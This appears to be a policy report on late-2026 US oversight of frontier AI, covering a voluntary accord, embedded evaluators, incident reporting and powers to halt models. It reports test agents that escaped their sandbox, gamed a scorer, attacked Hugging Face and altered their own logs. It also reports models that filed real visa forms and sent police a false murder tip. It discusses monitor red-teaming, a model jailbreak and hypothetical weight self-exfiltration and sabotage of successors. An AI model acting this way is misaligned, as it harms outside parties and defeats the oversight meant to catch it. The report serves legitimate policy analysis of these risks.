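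The accord also has no legal force, though its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". An earlier set of promises is a reason for caution. In July 2023 seven companies agreed with the Biden White House to safeguards that included some outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

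On 3 December 2026 the task force and the signatories agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). The statement lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
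| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgment that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". Dates do make failure easier to see, since from 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But the companies agreed only to hire auditors by then, and the White House statement gives no date for a first audit. The standards and the board review are also due that day, so directors may be reviewing controls that engineers finished the same week. When the Force's report is due on 12 February, the Force will be able to tell the president whether the companies have put these measures in place, but it will probably be too early to tell him whether the measures work.

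### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An auditor who visits for two weeks sees what the company has prepared. An evaluator embedded in the company could follow a training run as it happens, read the monitoring records and ask an engineer why nobody acted on an alarm. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

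Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture does not meet.

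Later in October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it model access and usage credit.

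These are strong terms, but six people is a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, but he would still rather have them there than not.

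OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four groups:

- Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. METR had proposed a broader survey.
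- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI says this is the first phase of a longer programme and fulfils its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, can speak only to some staff, and do not check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The last omission is the most serious, because outsiders can test a released model but cannot observe whether a company follows its own rules.

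Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals might make other researchers hesitant to answer evaluators' questions.

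Outsiders have already found problems, even with limited access. In October, METR (2026) reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. No test of a finished model would have revealed them, because they were in the company's monitoring.

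### What the Institute for Progress recommends

None of these evaluators works for the government. The Institute for Progress report, published on 6 August, proposes changing that. It also recommends that companies share some information voluntarily and that Congress require them to share other information.

The voluntary part covers the science of AI progress and how far each company has automated its research, including how it divides computing power between tasks. IFP expects that sharing general technical measures, though not cutting-edge breakthroughs, would do little harm to the American lead, since most frontier developers in the United States and China probably know those measures already. It opposes requiring these disclosures by law and hopes that employees will press their managers to publish. That seems optimistic, because a company whose agents had suddenly doubled the pace of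 its research would have a strong commercial reason to keep quiet, and officials would want to know about that company more than any other.

The mandatory part covers how companies manage the risks of automated research, what incidents they have, how they protect whistleblowers and what values they train their models to follow. Bills before Congress already include much of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. Either would give the federal government information it now gets only if a company volunteers it. But bills this Congress has not passed lapse in early January, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce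 them.

The report recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present budget. IFP had earlier recommended a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million, so support for a larger budget extends beyond the administration's critics. IFP also wants the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI and the NSA to concentrate on cybersecurity, which would reverse their roles under the June order.

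CAISI would need more than money to see inside a company. The report recommends stationing CAISI staff in the frontier companies and giving the centre a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. Unlike METR's researchers, the resident staff could hold security clearances and tell the government what they found the same day. Companies might reasonably worry that the White House would use these staff to gather material against a firm it disliked, and IFP itself warns against setting up a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. The risk of misuse would be lower if a law stated what the staff could examine and who could see their reports.

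### Whether the companies can police themselves

Defenders of self-regulation argue that the people who built a monitoring system know its weaknesses and can change it in an afternoon, while a federal rule takes months to write and may be outdated by the time it is finished. Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent harm. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that an AI model that breaks into a customer's network is a business risk.

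In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the six signatories to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets rules for its own members. American finance has one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen thinks the six should not run theirs alone, because nobody would trust them to define safety and then judge their own compliance. He would also admit government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier models. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer.

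Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency with legal powers supervises FINRA. The White House accord lacks these penalties and this supervision, and a company can leave it whenever it likes.

Critics also question the companies' incentives, and CNBC reports that they compare the arrangement to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. If a company halts a research project after a bad audit, it alone bears the losses from the delay while its rivals carry on. If it continues and causes a catastrophe, most of the harm falls on people with no stake in the company. Even a careful board may therefore accept more risk than the public would. After the June order, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the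 government must be able to block dangerous releases, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

The companies have to do the daily monitoring, as the argument from expertise holds, because no federal agency could watch thousands of agents at six companies. Even a strict law would leave most of that work to them. But their expertise doesn't justify keeping an auditor's findings from the government. Congress could leave the controls to the companies and still require them to send every serious audit finding to CAISI.

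### How quickly Washington would find out

Suppose that in February 2027 an unreleased model at one of the six signatories starts planting flaws in the code it writes for its successor. The company's own monitoring has the best chance of catching this. At Anthropic, METR's researchers might notice too. The federal government has no reliable way to find out unless the company, an evaluator or a whistleblower reports it. If the same thing happened at Microsoft or Amazon, even the accord's commitments would not apply.

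Information could also arrive late. METR's outside reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. Two or three months is quick for a careful review, but the company may have finished training its next model by then.

Even if officials heard in time, neither the accord nor the embedded evaluators' contracts would let them halt the work. METR can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run. California can penalise a company that breaks its disclosure law, but that does not give it the power to order the company to switch off a model.

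Action would be most likely to succeed at this stage, because the model is still on the company's own computers, with no customers relying on it and no published copy to download. The company can contain the model by shutting down those computers, unless it has already copied itself elsewhere or a spy has stolen it. For now, the company also decides whether anyone in Washington learns about the model this early.

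## Learning of incidents in time

During 2026, AI agents that American companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers, submitted real government forms and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Most warnings to Washington about these incidents came from the company responsible, often weeks or months late, and in the most serious case the victim noticed first.

### The attack on Hugging Face

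In July, OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype, used only internally, could hack. It turned off the usual cyber safeguards and meant to keep the models in a sealed test environment. METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

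The agents had already found a way to produce answers to the test without solving its problems. They expected the automated scorer to reject those answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions, which a company would use to find out what its agents had done.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face discovered it without help from OpenAI or the government. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its AI-assisted monitoring distinguished the intrusion from routine alerts. Its staff then tried to use commercial frontier models to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours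 instead of the usual days. The company reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI didn't know either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert pointed to unusual activity on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts those ten days from the start of the attack. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

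OpenAI had missed earlier chances to respond. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone, 2026) reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the open internet in late May. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity again on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company let the tests continue each time. OpenAI has conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

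It is less clear what OpenAI told the government. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But when Casar asked OpenAI which agencies it had informed, the company did not name any in its reply. He also objected that the outside investigators could examine events only up to 13 July, so they could not follow what happened inside OpenAI's own systems afterward.

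A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders urged the administration to open a fuller, independent inquiry, MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. In September, Axios reported that a Republican-led Senate subcommittee, which normally oversees disaster management, was investigating how OpenAI had handled the breach.

### Incidents that took months to surface

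In July, Anthropic began rereading the transcripts of its tests, according to a company statement quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company disclosed at the end of the month that its models had breached three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

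TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. It also reports that a malicious software package from one of these tests ended up on 15 outside systems, including one at a security vendor.

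Anthropic then widened its search to less serious cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications in all. Every one was incomplete, and the department processed none.

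Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A spam filter stopped the message before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

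On 18 June, OpenAI's agents breached an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, and that Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an outside research group, recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents apparently from OpenAI.

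The figures in brackets below are days since the event began, and a dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Who noticed or reported it | Company knew | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic | July | — | 30 July (at least 91 for the earliest) |
| Gemini breach, May | Google confirmed it | — | — | About September (about 120) |
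| OpenAI agents reach the open internet, 26 May | OpenAI | Late May | — | 26 August, in full (92) |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI notified Australia | — | 10 September (84) | — |
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July (9) | By 16 July, from Hugging Face (5) | 16 July (5) |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic | 28 September (72) | 7 October (81) | 9 October (83) |
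| Visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | Anthropic | Late September | 8 October (at least 130 for May, 38 for August) | 9 October |
| OpenAI agents on US government sites, summer | OpenAI; Transluce for the Education Department | — | — | By 25 September |

Accounts of the visa applications differ on one date. PJ Media dates the 19 August applications to 2025, which would mean they went unreported for more than 400 days. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the New York Times, dates all 20 applications to between May and August 2026. The table uses MeriTalk's dates.

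### What the record leaves out

As far as the public accounts show, no US agency was the first to notice any of these eight cases, including those on the government's own websites. The State Department received 20 unfinished forms and had no obvious reason to suspect an AI model, since people often abandon forms. The Philadelphia filter caught the false tip but treated it as ordinary spam.

Most of the evidence was in the companies' test records, which officials could not see, so it would be unfair to conclude that the agencies are incompetent. The NSA may also have noticed incidents that it keeps classified. But if an agency had spotted one of these eight cases first, it would have had little reason to stay silent once the company disclosed it, so probably few of the eight were early federal detections that remain secret.

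The table can't show how often such incidents happen, because it includes only those that somebody found and disclosed. A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half the incidents affected an outside party. The article's broader tally, which adds other documented instances, is more than 80. Its author works for a company that sells security services, but the higher figure is plausible because one disclosure can cover several events.

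The lags in the table are probably too short as well, because it omits incidents that have not yet been discovered. If someone discovers in February 2027 that an agent entered a hospital's network the previous June, that case will have a lag of more than seven months. Anthropic appears three times partly because it searched its old transcripts and published what it found, so the table does not rank companies. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED similarly pointed out that silence from other developers did not mean they had no failures.

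Officials could estimate the number of missed incidents if two teams searched the same records independently. Suppose Anthropic's staff find 20 incidents in a set of transcripts, METR's researchers find 10, and 5 are on both lists. Anthropic's staff found half of the incidents on METR's list, so they may have found about half of all incidents, which would put the total near 40. The true total would probably be higher, because incidents that are hard for one team to spot are often hard for the other too. The federal plans so far do not require a second search.

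### The federal reporting system

The Super Intelligence Force made its first demand on 9 October, the day Anthropic told it about the visa applications. It said companies must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it said in a statement. Stan reports that the Force's leaders also warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Force did not explain how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

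On 15 October the Force assigned Emil Michael to design a process for companies to alert the government to breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. On 12 November he told members about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA. Michael's office at the Department of War can handle classified reports, which is an advantage if an agent has accessed a military network. But the department also buys AI from these companies, and they may hesitate to tell a large customer about problems with their products.

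The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October are more detailed. The AI Action Plan had called for work on AI incident response in July 2025, as Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, told a NIST workshop in May. The practices therefore came out fifteen months after the instruction and three months after the attack on Hugging Face. They cover five stages:

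- **Prepare:** limit what agents can reach, test those limits and make sure that staff can shut agents down quickly.
- **Detect:** define what each agent may do and monitor for actions outside those bounds.
- **Respond:** stop the activity and preserve the model and its environment for investigators.
- **Recover:** check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.
- **Report:** meet existing legal duties, and voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses.

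The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the last recommended practice is to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

The practices also define what companies should report. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A "near-miss" falls short of that but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. National Law Review lists examples from the agencies, including an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation or makes a payment nobody approved.

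By this definition, OpenAI should have reported what its agents did in May, well before they attacked another company. The definition covers loss of control well but leaves out misuse, because actions induced by an attacker count as instructed. If a criminal tricked a hospital's AI agent into deleting patient records, the developer would have no control incident to report, even though the hospital would have a cybersecurity incident. Michael's process, which is meant to cover hacks and jailbreaks, may fill that gap.

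The practices also include little about the organisations that agents break into. TechRadar objects that none of the known victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit, although the document is written mainly for companies that do. Before its logs expire, a victim needs to know which accounts the agent used and what it copied, but reporting an incident to CAISI does not guarantee that anyone will tell the victim.

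NIST also plans to revise its main manual on incident response and form a community of specialists to share lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These steps should help companies that already want to report incidents, but other companies could ignore them.

### What a legal deadline would change

A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make reporting compulsory. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 25 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days from discovery to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders and committee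 chairs. It would also decide which models are covered and, after consulting developers and other experts, set the severity threshold for incidents.

The 2026 incidents give a rough idea of what the deadline would achieve.

- **The Philadelphia tip.** Anthropic took 72 days to find the message and nine more to tell the police. A seven-day limit would have saved two days out of 81, and the report would have gone to the Commerce Department first.
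- **The Hugging Face attack.** OpenAI went public one day after it identified its agents, so the deadline would have made no difference.
- **The agents that reached the internet on 26 May.** OpenAI's team noticed them at about that time. A report would have been due around 2 June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, if the department's thresholds covered the event.

The law would therefore have helped most with the least dramatic event. Its usefulness depends on the threshold officials choose, because a rule limited to serious harm would have missed the May warning. California's law has this weakness because it requires developers to notify the state's emergency services office within 15 days only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. According to KQED, the law also expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, and reports to the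 state office do not have to become public.

The deadline would not have avoided most of the delay in the Philadelphia case, because the seven days start only when the company discovers the problem. A reporting law could therefore discourage careful searches, because a company that never reads its transcripts never has to report anything. Congress could prevent this by requiring companies to keep records that agents cannot alter and to review them within a fixed time. The October practices already recommend protected logs.

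Voluntary reporting has a stronger case than its critics usually acknowledge. Anthropic disclosed cases with minimal real-world effect that a legal threshold might well have excluded. Companies that trust officials may tell them about a problem before fully understanding it, but the threat of penalties may make them wait until their lawyers have settled the wording. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, also favours using existing laws and agencies against concrete harms, and suggests that large AI companies asking for new regulation may hope to shape the rules in their own favour.

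But a voluntary system is hardest on the companies that search most thoroughly. Anthropic found and reported its old incidents, and then the police publicly rebuked it and the White House warned it. A competitor that never looked would have avoided both. If the law required every company to search and report, honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage. Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and the 2026 cases support requiring it whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission.

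### Protecting the report without excusing the harm

Hoefer explains that a company's candid incident report may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. These details help other developers avoid the same failure, but they also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company.

The conflict is sharper because one of the Force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies over alleged rogue-agent incidents. A company that reports an incident to the Force could therefore be giving evidence to the head of the agency investigating it. The administration wants companies to report freely but also wants to hold them liable. "If your product does that, you are responsible," Clayton said of AI systems that hack websites, according to MeriTalk.

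Existing law may not support him. The Force plans to work with the Justice Department and other agencies to apply existing civil and criminal laws. Legal experts doubt that product liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. The main federal anti-hacking statute, for instance, generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face. If liability is already this uncertain, a broad promise of immunity would leave victims with very little legal recourse.

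American aviation handles the same conflict by treating accidents and near-misses differently. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. Families can still sue the airline for damages, but they can't use the board's report on the cause as evidence. For smaller errors, NASA has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

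Under the aviation rules, OpenAI, which noticed on 26 May that agents had reached the internet, would have sent a protected report by 5 June to a body that could not punish it. That body would have warned other developers without naming OpenAI. Anthropic's misconfigured tests date back to April, so the warning might have led it to check its transcripts a month earlier. The July attack would have counted as an accident, because the agents entered another company's systems. OpenAI would have had to notify the government on 20 July, as soon as it knew, and would have had no protection from Hugging Face's claims.

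Thousands of pilots can report incidents anonymously, but so few companies train frontier models that a description of the test may be enough to identify the company. An AI agent's intrusion is also easier to hide than a plane crash, because the only traces may be in records held by the developer and the victim. Anonymity would therefore protect AI companies less than a rule barring courts and regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. Courts and regulators would still need access to the logs, emails and testimony behind the report. Otherwise a company could report its most damaging facts simply to keep them out of court.

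The choice of agency also matters. CAISSI would be more like NASA than the Force is, because it has technical staff and no power to punish. But its officials now report informally to a White House office, so companies may doubt that a confidential report would stay at the centre. A law would need to specify who may read the reports and for what purpose.

The liability proposal that the Force discussed on 12 November is narrower than this. Members considered how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, disclose security weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reports. The statement did not describe similar protection for AI developers, so the proposal would help a power company that an AI agent has attacked, but not the company that built the agent.

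There is a good case for protecting victims first, because they did not create the danger and their reports can expose incidents that a developer has missed, as Hugging Face's did. Protection from legal claims should still have conditions. For example, a hospital that ignored repeated warnings about its security could be protected for reporting an attack promptly but remain responsible for ignoring the warnings.

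The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already protects some of this sharing, is due to expire in December 2026. The act helps businesses exchange information about digital threats with each other and with the government. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break rules on wiretapping or surveillance. Without it, a bank's security team could still warn others about an attack, but its lawyers would have more reason to advise delay. Renewing the act would be one of the easier ways to learn of AI-driven attacks sooner.

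Other cyber rules for critical infrastructure are moving from voluntary to mandatory reporting. Proposed rules from CISA would require operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. These deadlines are shorter than the seven days in the House AI bill, but they apply only to the target of an attack. If an AI agent broke into a power company's systems, the cyber rules would require the company to report the intrusion, but not the agent's developer. Officials need reports from both, because the victim knows what the agent reached and the developer can find out what else the same agent has entered.

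### What officials could do with a warning

Reporting an attack to the federal government is more useful before or after it than while it is happening. Beforehand, a near-miss can show that a company's controls are failing, and afterwards, other possible victims need to know to check their systems. The attack on Hugging Face peaked over three days, so even an immediate report to Washington would have done less to stop it than Hugging Face's own security team did. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop also warned that agent failures could unfold faster than human responders can react.

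The US government did not reliably receive either kind of warning in 2026. It depended on companies that had not finished reading their own records, on victims with good monitoring, and on a few outside researchers. A smaller organisation than Hugging Face might never have identified what had entered its network.

No federal statute requires companies to meet the Force's demand for disclosure, though Moran's bill would create a legal duty. Informal pressure may be enough with a cooperative company, as Anthropic's October disclosures suggest, but it is weakest when a company believes nobody will find out about the incident.

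Late warnings also limit what action can achieve. An agency that learns of a stolen password the same day can cancel it before anyone uses it again. Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days, when it could still repair the portal but could not prevent what the agents had already done. If agents had copied a dangerous model to outside computers that June, officials would have started searching in September without knowing how many more copies existed.

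## Stopping a dangerous system and limiting the harm

How hard it is to stop a dangerous AI system depends mostly on where the system is running. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. But if a thief has copied the model's weights (its trained parameters), neither the company nor the government can be sure of finding every copy.

### Four places a dangerous model could be

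A model that has never left its company is the easiest to stop, because the company's engineers control the servers, network connections and accounts its agents use, and no customers depend on it. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. It then decided one workload at a time what could safely resume. OpenAI switched the agents off quickly, but it had taken more than a week to learn that they were its own. No federal official has clear legal authority to order such a shutdown, so for now the government depends on the company's judgement.

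When customers use a model over the internet, it runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can withdraw it within hours. The federal government has forced a withdrawal once, with a letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Withdrawing a model does more damage after release because people rely on it. If a hospital uses it to sort test results, a sudden shutdown could harm patients. The developer can often try something narrower first, such as closing one customer's account or blocking requests about software flaws. Under NSPM-11, however, the developer needs the government's approval to disable models on classified networks.

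Published or stolen weights are much harder to contain. Prosecutors can charge a thief and a court can order an American website to remove the files, but everyone who has already downloaded them keeps a working copy.

Hardware still limits who can use a stolen copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so running it usually requires several expensive chips working together. Officials could ask American cloud companies not to host it. That would slow down a criminal gang but do little against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

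An agent already working on outside computers may be easy or very hard to stop, depending on where its model runs. Many agents consist of a small program that sends each decision to a model on the developer's servers. If the developer cuts off the model, the program cannot choose its next step. The agents in the 2026 breaches appear to have worked this way. Congressman Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's agents roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI could have stopped them at any moment if it had known. But cutting off the model does not remove what an agent has left behind, such as new accounts or the malicious package from Anthropic's tests.

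If an agent has copied its own weights to rented or hijacked servers, the developer cannot shut those copies down itself. Stopping them depends on the servers' owners, internet providers and the police in every country where a copy is running. American law has a precedent for part of this work. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court warrants to delete PlugX, a Chinese hacking group's malware, from more than 4,200 computers in the United States. The operation took months and relied on a self-delete command that the malware's makers had built in. A capable agent would not come with such a command and might move to other servers as soon as the first copies disappeared.

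### Keeping thieves away from the weights

Officials can do little after a model's weights are stolen, so preventing theft matters more than any recovery plan. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and defined five levels of security. The lowest level keeps out amateurs, and the highest is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The researchers expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level.

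One defence against theft of a model's weights is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. An employee could still carry the weights out on a storage drive, so a company also has to restrict who can access them.

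The NSA's AI Security Center offers companies this kind of help, but they can turn it down. A company also has less to gain from strong security than the country does, because people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a theft.

### What federal law allows

No federal statute expressly lets officials halt a training run or recall an AI model. To do either, they would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

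| Power | What it permits | Could it halt training? | Could it withdraw a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign national | Not directly, though barring foreign staff could disrupt the work | It did in June 2026, on a disputed legal basis |
| Emergency economic powers | Block dealings with a foreign connection after the president declares an emergency | No clear basis for training inside the country | Perhaps for foreign users; untested |
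| Defense Production Act | Put defence orders first, allocate scarce goods and services, collect information from industry | Only by diverting computing power elsewhere; untested | No clear basis |
| Criminal law | Prosecute offenders, seize property, remove malware with a warrant | Perhaps through a seizure; untested | Perhaps through a seizure; untested |
| Consumer protection law | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices and ask a court for an order | Untested | Possible by court order or settlement; untested for a frontier model |
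| CISA directives | Tell civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product | No | Only from those agencies' networks |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most American sanctions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, so a ban on foreign access to a model would have some precedent. But the act exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. An existing emergency order on information technology is also a poor fit for such a ban, because the government designed it for imports.

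The Defense Production Act is the most broadly worded of these laws. A president might stop a training run indirectly by claiming that national defence required the company's chips for other work. No president has tried this, and the company would probably argue in court that the government didn't actually want the chips. The act's main powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

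Consumer law has already forced companies to delete AI models, but slowly. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case over facial recognition in its shops. The conduct in the complaint had ended in 2020. Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and the models it had built from them.

CISA can act much faster, but its orders bind only civilian federal agencies. At the end of January 2024, it gave them about two days to disconnect vulnerable remote-access products made by the software company Ivanti. It could also order them to disconnect a compromised AI model, but private hospitals and power companies would have to decide for themselves whether to do the same.

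### The suspension of Fable 5

Export controls are the only power the government has used to take a frontier model away from the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The letter barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

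The government and Anthropic described the danger very differently. David Sacks, giving the government's position, said that a trusted partner had got around Fable's safeguards and shown the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

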